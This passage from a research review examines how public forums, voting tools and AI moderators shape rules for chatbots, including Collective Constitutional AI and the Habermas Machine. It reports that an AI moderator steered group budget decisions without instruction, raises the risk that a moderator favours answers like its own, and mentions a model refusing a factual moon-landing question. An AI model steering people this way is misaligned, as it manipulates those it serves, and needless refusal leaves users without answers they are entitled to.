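effect of the forum = change among participants − change in the control group

In Germany, for example, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.91 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among participants and by 0.45 in the control group, a difference of 0.46. The next table gives this difference for five proposals, with statistically significant figures in bold.

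| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | **−1.15** | −0.46 | **−0.49** | **−0.60** |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | **0.57** | 0.33 | **0.99** | **0.51** |
| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | 0.30 | **1.01** | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Let a joke-telling character give answers that some people find offensive | −0.41 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
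| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 0.24 | −0.42 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

The forum had its most consistent effect on privacy. In all four countries, participants moved against the secret use of past conversations and towards use that people can control. The weekend of briefings and expert panels hardly changed their views on offensive jokes. By the end, 52.7% of Americans would let a joke-telling character give answers that some people find offensive, but no other country had a majority in favour, so the forum did not settle whether an AI should tell jokes like the one about Scots.

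Of the 144 comparisons (36 proposals in four countries), 30 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the forum probably changed some opinions, but a few of the 30 are likely to be false positives. The tests also appear to treat people from the same small group as independent.

The control groups have weaknesses too. Of the people invited to the forum, 39% took part, while 74% of those assigned to the control group completed the second survey. People willing to give up a weekend may be more open to changing their minds. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. These initial differences partly explain the large German shift towards national sources. Participants started 0.70 points below the control group, then rose by 0.48 while the control group fell by 0.53.

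Using chatbots, as well as discussing them, may have changed participants' opinions. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Some people apparently tried one because of the forum, and using a chatbot might affect someone's views as much as spending the same amount of time discussing it.

The report mostly covers average opinions, but it says that the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together. In a separate analysis, Goyal and colleagues found that opinions converged on more questions among participants than in the control group. Nesta's workshops suggest that a live expert may add little to good briefings, but the Meta forums provide no test of this because every group had access to experts.

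### Later forums on AI agents

Later forums discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for people. In October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, with around 1,000 more in control groups. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making clear what they are doing.

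In 2023, agreement that people would feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose after deliberation in all four countries, though by only 0.1 points in Brazil, but in 2024 a similar statement about AI lost support. The countries, technology and briefings had all changed, so the 2024 result isn't a failed replication. The difference is still a reason not to assume that any informed public would reach the same view as one forum.

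In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States joined a forum backed by six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* notes that academics and civil society groups checked the briefings, and that some also sat on the expert panels. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of agents for complex medical or financial tasks. They became more open to such uses if the agent needed a person's final approval.

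That last finding is useful because it identifies a condition under which people who disagree might accept the same policy. For example, two people with different views of AI in banking could both accept an agent that asks before it moves money. The published summaries don't report how many people changed their minds in this way.

### Voting on each other's rules

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains a model to prefer answers that fit them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used an online tool called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals by choosing agree, disagree or pass.

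The process had no moderator or expert, and participants could not reply to each other. It was therefore closer to individual reflection than to group discussion, although people did see ideas they might not have had themselves.

The researchers still influenced the result. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and wrote 21 opening statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicate, offensive, unclear or irrelevant ones. The researchers rewrote some statements instead of deleting them.

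To choose among the rest, they used a score called *group-aware consensus*. A program first sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and then multiplies the groups' levels of support:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees × …

Suppose two thirds of participants are in group 1 and one third in group 2. If 95% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 support a statement, it has 73% support overall but a score of only 0.29. The method is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one.

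The program found two groups. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which resulted in a cut-off score of 0.723. If both groups supported a statement equally, about 85% of each would have had to agree for it to qualify. This is a demanding standard, though the researchers did not choose it for that reason.

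The score also depends on how many groups the program finds. A statement with 90% support in every group would score 0.81 and pass if there were two groups, but score 0.66 and fail if there were four. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection because either of the two groups could block a statement, but a minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not.

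Participants agreed about most statements. On a polarisation index from 0 (everyone on one side) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25. If nobody had passed, that would mean a split of about 88% to 12%. But many of the statements were easy to support, such as the one asking AI to be respectful. People also voted only once on each statement, so nobody knows whether the process changed any minds or if people would vote the same way a month later.

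### Did the public's rules change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two versions did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's version showed less social bias in all nine areas of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It also gave fuller answers to some controversial questions with factual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other version refused to answer.

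Human raters found the two versions about equally helpful. They slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant. The paper's table labels this score "harmfulness", but its text treats a higher score as better.

The experiment is good evidence that a constitution written by the public can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of how well it followed the principles. The experiment also can't show whether discussion would have produced a better constitution, because it compared the public's rules with a company's rather than with rules written by a group that had met and talked.

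### Communities that wrote rules but rarely used the result

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a later attempt to let smaller communities do the same. Members again proposed principles and voted on them, with the same consensus score. The system checks each question against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles and revises it, all without retraining a model.

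The write-up describes three of the communities: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and the Second Life Project, for people returning from long prison sentences. Members of the last group wanted a chatbot to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. They knew that therapists employed by parole departments could pass on what they said, so standard advice to seek help might put them at risk. The organisers think outside experts would probably have missed this need. The example is a good argument for letting affected people judge answers without an expert in charge.

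All three communities completed their constitutions, but members often made little use of the chatbots. The organisers point out that anyone who wants a different answer from a personal chatbot can change the prompt. They also found that people tend to propose abstract values before they identify concrete needs. Agreeing that an AI should be fair is much easier than saying what a fair answer would look like.

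The write-up includes no figures for participation, agreement or the quality of the answers, so the low use could have several causes. Even so, people can apparently agree on principles without wanting the resulting chatbot. Asking members to compare actual answers would have tested this more directly. The organisers now recommend starting with specific questions that existing chatbots get wrong.

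### Letting participants choose and discuss the examples

Participants in the Bergman study discussed answers that researchers had selected, whereas those in *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) created most of their own examples. The pilot involved a group of students at MIT and a group of professionals from India. They talked to a chatbot designed to help with history lessons, labelled the values they saw in its answers, and then met to decide which qualities mattered most. The researchers trained them in the labelling method but kept moderation to a minimum.

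Participants also labelled a few shared answers. MIT students described the same account of Thanksgiving as "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". Some of these labels are compatible, since an answer can be factual and still incomplete. Both groups used the word "bias", but the Indian professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the students were more concerned with race and cultural framing, a difference that counting uses of the word would have missed.

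Discussion helped participants clarify what they meant. In one exchange, they debated whether accuracy and citations were separate qualities or whether a factual claim always needs a source. A group can resolve this kind of misunderstanding without an expert. But the pilot's reported results don't include how far members agreed before and after discussion. Even with those figures, the groups would be difficult to compare because each had held different conversations with the chatbot.

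Soni and colleagues also discuss Wikibench, a 2024 system in which a community builds a dataset for evaluating AI. Members deliberate about the data, and the system allows for uncertainty and disagreement as well as consensus. It is therefore a closer model for independent deliberation on labels than a vote on general principles is. A developer could use such a dataset to separate the answers a community rejects from those its members disagree about.

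### Should the public have to agree?

The search for consensus has attracted criticism. In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to influence AI. The company wanted methods that could work at scale and required at least 500 participants. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the teams' reports, approached all ten teams and interviewed people from about half of them. They found that nearly all the projects were variations on the same idea, in which people vote on statements and a mathematical procedure picks out the ones with broad support.

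Moats and Ganguly argue that values may become less useful as more people share them. Republicans and Democrats might agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but this gives a chatbot little guidance on everyday questions. They also worry that large voting blocs will drown out small groups. Recursive Public, one of the funded teams, was similarly concerned about hiding the variety of opinions. It used language models to group related statements as a starting point for discussion.

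Another team, Case Law for AI, replaced principles with specific situations. Participants chose between possible answers to a user whose guest had overstayed, and the team varied details such as the state and the length of the stay. A developer could do the same with the scholarship exchange by changing the user's income or years of work. Unlike a principle such as "be fair", this would show which facts people think should change the answer.

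The organisers have reasonable arguments for seeking consensus. A company with one general model has to choose how it behaves even when people disagree, and rules supported by different groups are easier to defend than rules written by a few employees. Huang and colleagues add that people may accept a result they dislike if the process was fair. The Meaning Alignment Institute, another of the funded teams, had a chatbot repeatedly ask people why they preferred a course of action. The institute argues that this moves people from political slogans to values that both sides share.

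Moats and Ganguly argue more convincingly against abstract principles than against consensus in general. The experience with Community Models supports their point that broad values are hard to turn into useful answers. Their own alternative, a small, informal session with teachers in Kolkata, revealed a practical worry the researchers had not expected, that students might learn to predict quiz questions written by ChatGPT. But it did not test how a company should act when two communities want different things from the same model.

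The criticism also doesn't apply to every project. Participants in STELA and the Meta forums held discussions but were never asked to reach a consensus, while Collective Constitutional AI looked for consensus without any discussion. Only a few projects combined the two. In CALMA, groups discussed which qualities mattered most. In Common Ground, another project that OpenAI funded, groups of three or four people chose principles together on video calls run by a chatbot. Most of the evidence on AI behaviour therefore comes from projects that lacked either discussion or a search for consensus.

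### Why the projects can't be compared with each other

It is tempting to treat STELA as the expert-moderated method and the voting projects as the independent one, then compare their rules. But the projects differ in too many other ways:

| Project | Who chose what people judged | Who ran the discussion | Who produced the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Researchers, using experts' themes | An expert moderator | Researchers, with checks by experts |
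| Meta forums | The organisers, with expert checks | An automated platform, with experts answering questions | Stanford researchers and BIT |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, after researchers' opening examples | Nobody | Researchers, from participants' votes |
| Community Models | Participants | Nobody | Software, from participants' votes |
| CALMA | Mostly participants | Participants, with minimal moderation | Participants |
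| Wikibench | The community | The community | The community |

The STELA rules and the public constitution both emphasise impartiality. This could mean that Americans want impartial chatbots whichever method a developer uses. It could also reflect which examples STELA used and which statements the public constitution project removed. The two projects also recruited very different people.

*Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025) is the closest experiment with a comparison. People tried to detect AI-generated text alone and then in groups. A chatbot that supported the discussion made no significant difference overall to how much people improved, though it seemed to help those who found group work effective. The chatbot was not a human expert, and the question of whether a machine wrote a passage has a right answer. The experiment therefore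 can't show whether an expert moderator would help a group agree on whether a chatbot was too dismissive.

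## Can a language model do the moderator's job?

Language models can write summaries that most of a group will endorse, and they can get quiet members to speak. Results are mixed on whether this helps groups agree. In one experiment, an AI moderator changed how groups divided money without significantly changing how much they agreed. None of the experiments below compares a language model with a professional moderator in a live discussion, and none of the live discussions was about AI outputs.

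### The attraction and the risk

Expert moderators are expensive. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports that the middle half of 316 American moderators on a hiring site charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. A language model costs far less and can run many groups at once. Unlike the automated platform in the Meta forums, it can also summarise what people say.

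If a panel is judging chatbot answers, an AI moderator may be the same kind of system as the one that wrote them. It might favour answers like its own, for instance by summarising the arguments for them more fully than the arguments against. No known study has tested whether this happens.

The survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) notes that many studies have found demographic and political biases in language models, and that these can get worse during a discussion. Instructing a model to play a neutral role may not remove them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label 825 remarks by tutors, with and without instructions to adopt the persona of one of two experts. The same model gave similar labels whichever persona it had (kappas of about 0.68 to 0.90), while different models with the same persona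 agreed less (0.48 to 0.64). A developer should therefore probably choose a moderator from a different model family than the one that produced the answers, and try more than one moderator.

### How the Habermas Machine works

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The members of a group never talk to each other. Each communicates privately with the program, an arrangement known as *caucus mediation*. A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in six steps:

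1. **Opinions:** each member privately writes a short paragraph, usually with reasons.
2. **Candidate statements:** a language model uses these opinions to write many possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings:** a second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. **Selection:** the program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the members the leading statements. The members then rank these themselves to choose a winner.
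5. **Critiques:** each member privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
6. **Revision:** the program writes new statements that take the critiques into account and repeats the selection. Members finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election in the fourth step can select a compromise that few people would rank first. Suppose five raters are discussing the scholarship answer, and the program is comparing three statements: (A) the answer is dismissive, (B) the chatbot should have admitted that it could not tell whether the user qualified, and (C) the answer is brief and useful.

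| Predicted ranking | Number of raters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 |

Only one rater puts B first, but three of the five prefer it to A, and three prefer it to C. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the Schulze method as an example of how to combine the rankings. If one statement beats each of the others in a head-to-head comparison, this method always chooses it, so here it would choose B.

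The program does not check facts. If all five raters believe in a scholarship rule that doesn't exist, the winning statement may repeat it.

### Better than amateurs

To compare the program with human moderators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to moderate. The moderators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members saw one statement from the moderator and one from the program, and preferred the program's 56% of the time.

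The program's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and members tended to like longer statements. But members still endorsed the program's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the program's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries and no more likely to include the minority's view.

This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional might have done better. The human moderators also had no critiques to work from, and critiques improved the program's statements in a separate test. Writing a statement is only part of a moderator's job. The participants in these groups did not speak, so no one had to interrupt a confident speaker or ask a quiet one for reasons.

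### Did the groups become less divided?

Tessler and colleagues measured division with a *group agreement* index:

group agreement = size of the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

A group of five that splits four to one scores 80 − 20, or 60. If the fifth person joins the majority, the index rises by 40 points to 100. In the three main sets of groups, the index rose by about 8 points on average after people used the program, which is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

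Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change, so exposure to other views can't explain the effect. A good summary might explain it, whether a person or a model writes it, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions also converged in the discussions where the human moderator's statement won. Participants gave their final answers at the end of the session, so the experiments don't show whether the convergence lasted.

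The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinions tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. This could mean that groups that follow the same procedure reach similar conclusions. But the same program wrote every group's statements, so a slant in the program could also produce this pattern. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the side that their statements favoured and found no significant link (p = 0.15). The estimated effect was in that direction, though, so the test doesn't rule out a small effect.

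### An AI moderator for a charity budget

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested moderation of live discussions. In their main study, 675 people in 225 groups of three divided a donation budget between charities. Each group did this three times, each time with a different set of three charities from a pool of nine. Members chose a split alone, discussed it by text chat for up to five minutes, then individually chose a final split.

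Every group had one discussion without a moderator and two moderated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, in random order. In one of the moderated discussions, the model mainly summarised. In the other, it checked for common problems from a list, such as agreement without reasons, and responded to them, often with questions.

Participants were dividing real money, a total of $7,200 across this study and a smaller one that compared three models. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went. This gave people a reason to match each other's splits whatever they privately thought, so even the individual final choices are weak evidence of persuasion.

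The researchers measured agreement by converting Krippendorff's alpha to a score from 0 to 100:

score = (300 × alpha + 100) / 4, with negative results counted as 0

Agreement rose slightly more with a moderator, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a fairly small effect, but scores after discussion were often so close to the maximum that there was little room for one. In the first round, the median score after discussion was 91.1, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.88. The overall median was 100, so at least half of the discussions ended with everyone choosing the same split. The result is therefore weak evidence about groups that start far apart.

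| | No moderator | Summarising moderator | Questioning moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from members per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood", from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Change in the share for the Global Fund for Women, in percentage points | – | −3.8 | −5.5 |

Participants nevertheless preferred the moderated discussions when they compared all three at the end. Many said that the moderator had made sure everyone was included. The table doesn't support this. Messages were no more evenly spread among members in moderated discussions, and people felt no more heard immediately afterwards. A developer who chose an AI moderator based on user ratings could easily choose one that doesn't help.

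### Steering without an instruction to steer

The last row of the table is more worrying. It shows a fall of 5.5 points, about a sixth of the 33% of the budget that each charity would get in an equal split. At Yale, human moderators changed votes by reading out endorsements, but nobody had told these models to favour or oppose a charity. In the transcripts, the models often seem to restate an unusual proposal in formal terms, which may have given it more weight. If one rater suggests a 2 out of 10 for the scholarship answer and the moderator announces "one proposal is a 2", the group may start bargaining from that score.

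The size of the shift is uncertain. Parisi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it covered nine charities and two kinds of moderator. Each charity came up in only about 75 discussions per condition, and members of the same group are not independent observations. Still, with a p-value below 0.001, the shift is hard to attribute to chance alone.

The five-minute discussions were also very short. A longer one might give a moderator time to uncover a real disagreement, or more chances to steer. The study had no human moderators for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have steered less, which is the question most relevant to a developer. Parisi and colleagues reasonably left them out because professionals rarely run five-minute meetings and because differences between human moderators would have complicated the comparison.

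Some of the drawbacks may depend on how much the moderator talks. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a language model derived one set of moderation rules from earlier group conversations. In 462 new conversations moderated under these rules, people felt more comfortable speaking and reported less friction than people in earlier groups whose AI moderators had followed hand-written instructions, and the new moderator used 29% fewer words. The two sets of groups took part at different times, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

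### Getting members to share what they know

Alsobay and colleagues gave each group member different facts, whereas everyone in the charity study had the same information. Their setup is closer to a panel where one rater happens to know about scholarships. The 281 groups of five each had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each person's facts favoured one city, but all the facts together favoured another. The researchers randomly assigned each group to have no moderator, a single message encouraging everyone to share information, a human moderator, or the language model GPT-4o as moderator.

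| | No moderator | Message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups moderated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a moderator, while human moderators made no clear difference. The model addressed individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human moderators. Some participants found this helpful and others felt singled out. The human moderators were ordinary participants with the same brief instructions as the model, so this comparison doesn't show how an expert moderator would have done.

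The extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in the second row could easily be due to chance. All five members reported the same choice in 254 of the 281 groups, yet only about a quarter of the 281 chose the best city. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that starting with a favourite influenced how members used what they learned later.

A newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. It gave 138 groups of three a similar task, choosing the best of three job candidates. After each message, GPT-5 judged whether it would help to summarise, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It wrote either to the whole group or privately to individual members, somewhat like the program that questions single raters. With either kind of moderation, all three members chose the right candidate in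 56.5% of groups, compared with 32.6% without it. Moderated groups were also more likely to vote unanimously.

These two findings overlap because a group counted as correct only if it was unanimous. A moderator could therefore raise the success rate just by persuading the third member to join two who were already right. That would still be useful here because the two were right, but in a dispute about a chatbot's tone, the same push towards unanimity could silence the third person.

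The experiments differ in too many ways to show why only one of them improved decisions. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model, smaller groups, better-timed messages and a moderator that challenged early agreement. They also offered a bonus for a unanimous correct choice.

Challenging the group may matter in disputes about values too. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, 16 students discussed Dutch climate policies with two kinds of AI moderator. More of them moved further in the direction their group already leaned when the moderator looked for common ground than when it raised missing perspectives. The study had only four groups, so it is barely more than an anecdote, but the result fits the evidence on like-minded groups. A moderator that looks for common ground might push a panel that already favours cautious chatbots further toward caution.

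### People who would rather not take part

An AI moderator can also change who joins the panel. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025). Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, such as checking facts, summarising contributions or detecting disruption. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. People were less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be worse.

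The deterrent effect was weaker among people who saw more benefits in AI and stronger among those who saw more risks. This is a serious problem for a panel on AI outputs, because the people most likely to stay away may also be the most critical of chatbots. The remaining members might then agree more easily and give higher scores, and the discussion would look successful to a developer who didn't know that critics were missing.

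Respondents were reacting to descriptions of a process they had not tried. Experience may change their minds, since participants in the city experiment tended to prefer whichever kind of moderation they had just had. But those participants had already agreed to take part. Organisers could measure the problem by randomly telling some invitees to expect a human moderator and others an AI, then comparing who accepts.

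### Simulating the experts

Replacing the people in the discussion would be cheaper still. He et al. tested this using two experts who had labelled tutors' remarks separately and then discussed their disagreements. For each of the 336 remarks on which the experts had initially disagreed, two copies of GPT-4o started from the experts' original labels and debated for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual consensus in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when each also had a persona based on one expert's doctoral thesis.

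Recovering half of the experts' decisions is a modest result, because choosing at random between the experts' two original labels would also be right about half the time if the experts always settled on one of them. The researchers counted unresolved debates as wrong, which lowered the scores somewhat. When the simulated experts started without the real experts' labels, they disagreed on 110 remarks, and debate produced the right label for only 21.8% of them.

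GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But simulated groups can also mislead by agreeing too readily. Shao gave AI agents the initial answers of people who had discussed the card puzzle. After Shao adjusted for differences in participation and scoring, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, so a developer could not use simulated agreement to predict whether a real panel would agree. The agents' consensus was also not a reliable sign of accuracy.

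He and colleagues had more success using models to choose which remarks experts should label. Six models labelled thousands of remarks, and the experts labelled some of those on which the models disagreed and explained their reasons. A model then used these reasons to rewrite the labelling rules. With the new rules, models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% with rules the experts had developed over six months. A developer could similarly use disagreements between models to choose which chatbot answers a human panel should discuss.

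### Is approval the same as agreement?

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that a polite process and a popular conclusion don't show that people have reasoned together. He uses the Deliberative Reason Index, calculated over every pair of group members:

index = 1 − 2 × average gap between similarity of reasons and similarity of preferences

Both similarities are correlations. If two raters want nearly the same thing from a chatbot (a correlation of 0.9) but for unrelated reasons (a correlation of 0), their index is 1 − 2 × 0.9, or −0.8. If their reasons had a correlation of 0.8 instead, the index would be 0.8. A vote to approve a joint statement would look the same in both cases.

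Flechtner's evidence comes from 1,980 discussions in which five AI agents considered topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions scored about as well as human ones for respect and justification, but the index rose only slightly. The agents' initial views were also about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies. He says the outputs of some systems, including the Habermas Machine, are given more weight than the evidence for AI reasoning justifies.

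His data don't test the Habermas Machine directly, because people write the opinions and critiques it uses and vote on its statements. The conceptual objection still applies, because the Habermas Machine experiments mainly measured approval and which side people took, not whether they shared reasons. After two thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. But after 60% of discussions, they said their view had not changed, so the program may often have put what people already thought into better words.

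Several of the program's creators answered a general version of this objection before Flechtner's paper came out, in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A useful statement can therefore say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Like Huang and colleagues, they add that people may accept a result because the process was fair. They present the statements as proposals for further discussion, not as binding decisions.

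This is a good defence of using the program to prepare a discussion, but a weaker defence of treating the winning statement as a verdict on a chatbot. The program's creators warn that maximising approval in large groups could produce short, bland statements, which would be as hard to apply to particular answers as the abstract values in Community Models.
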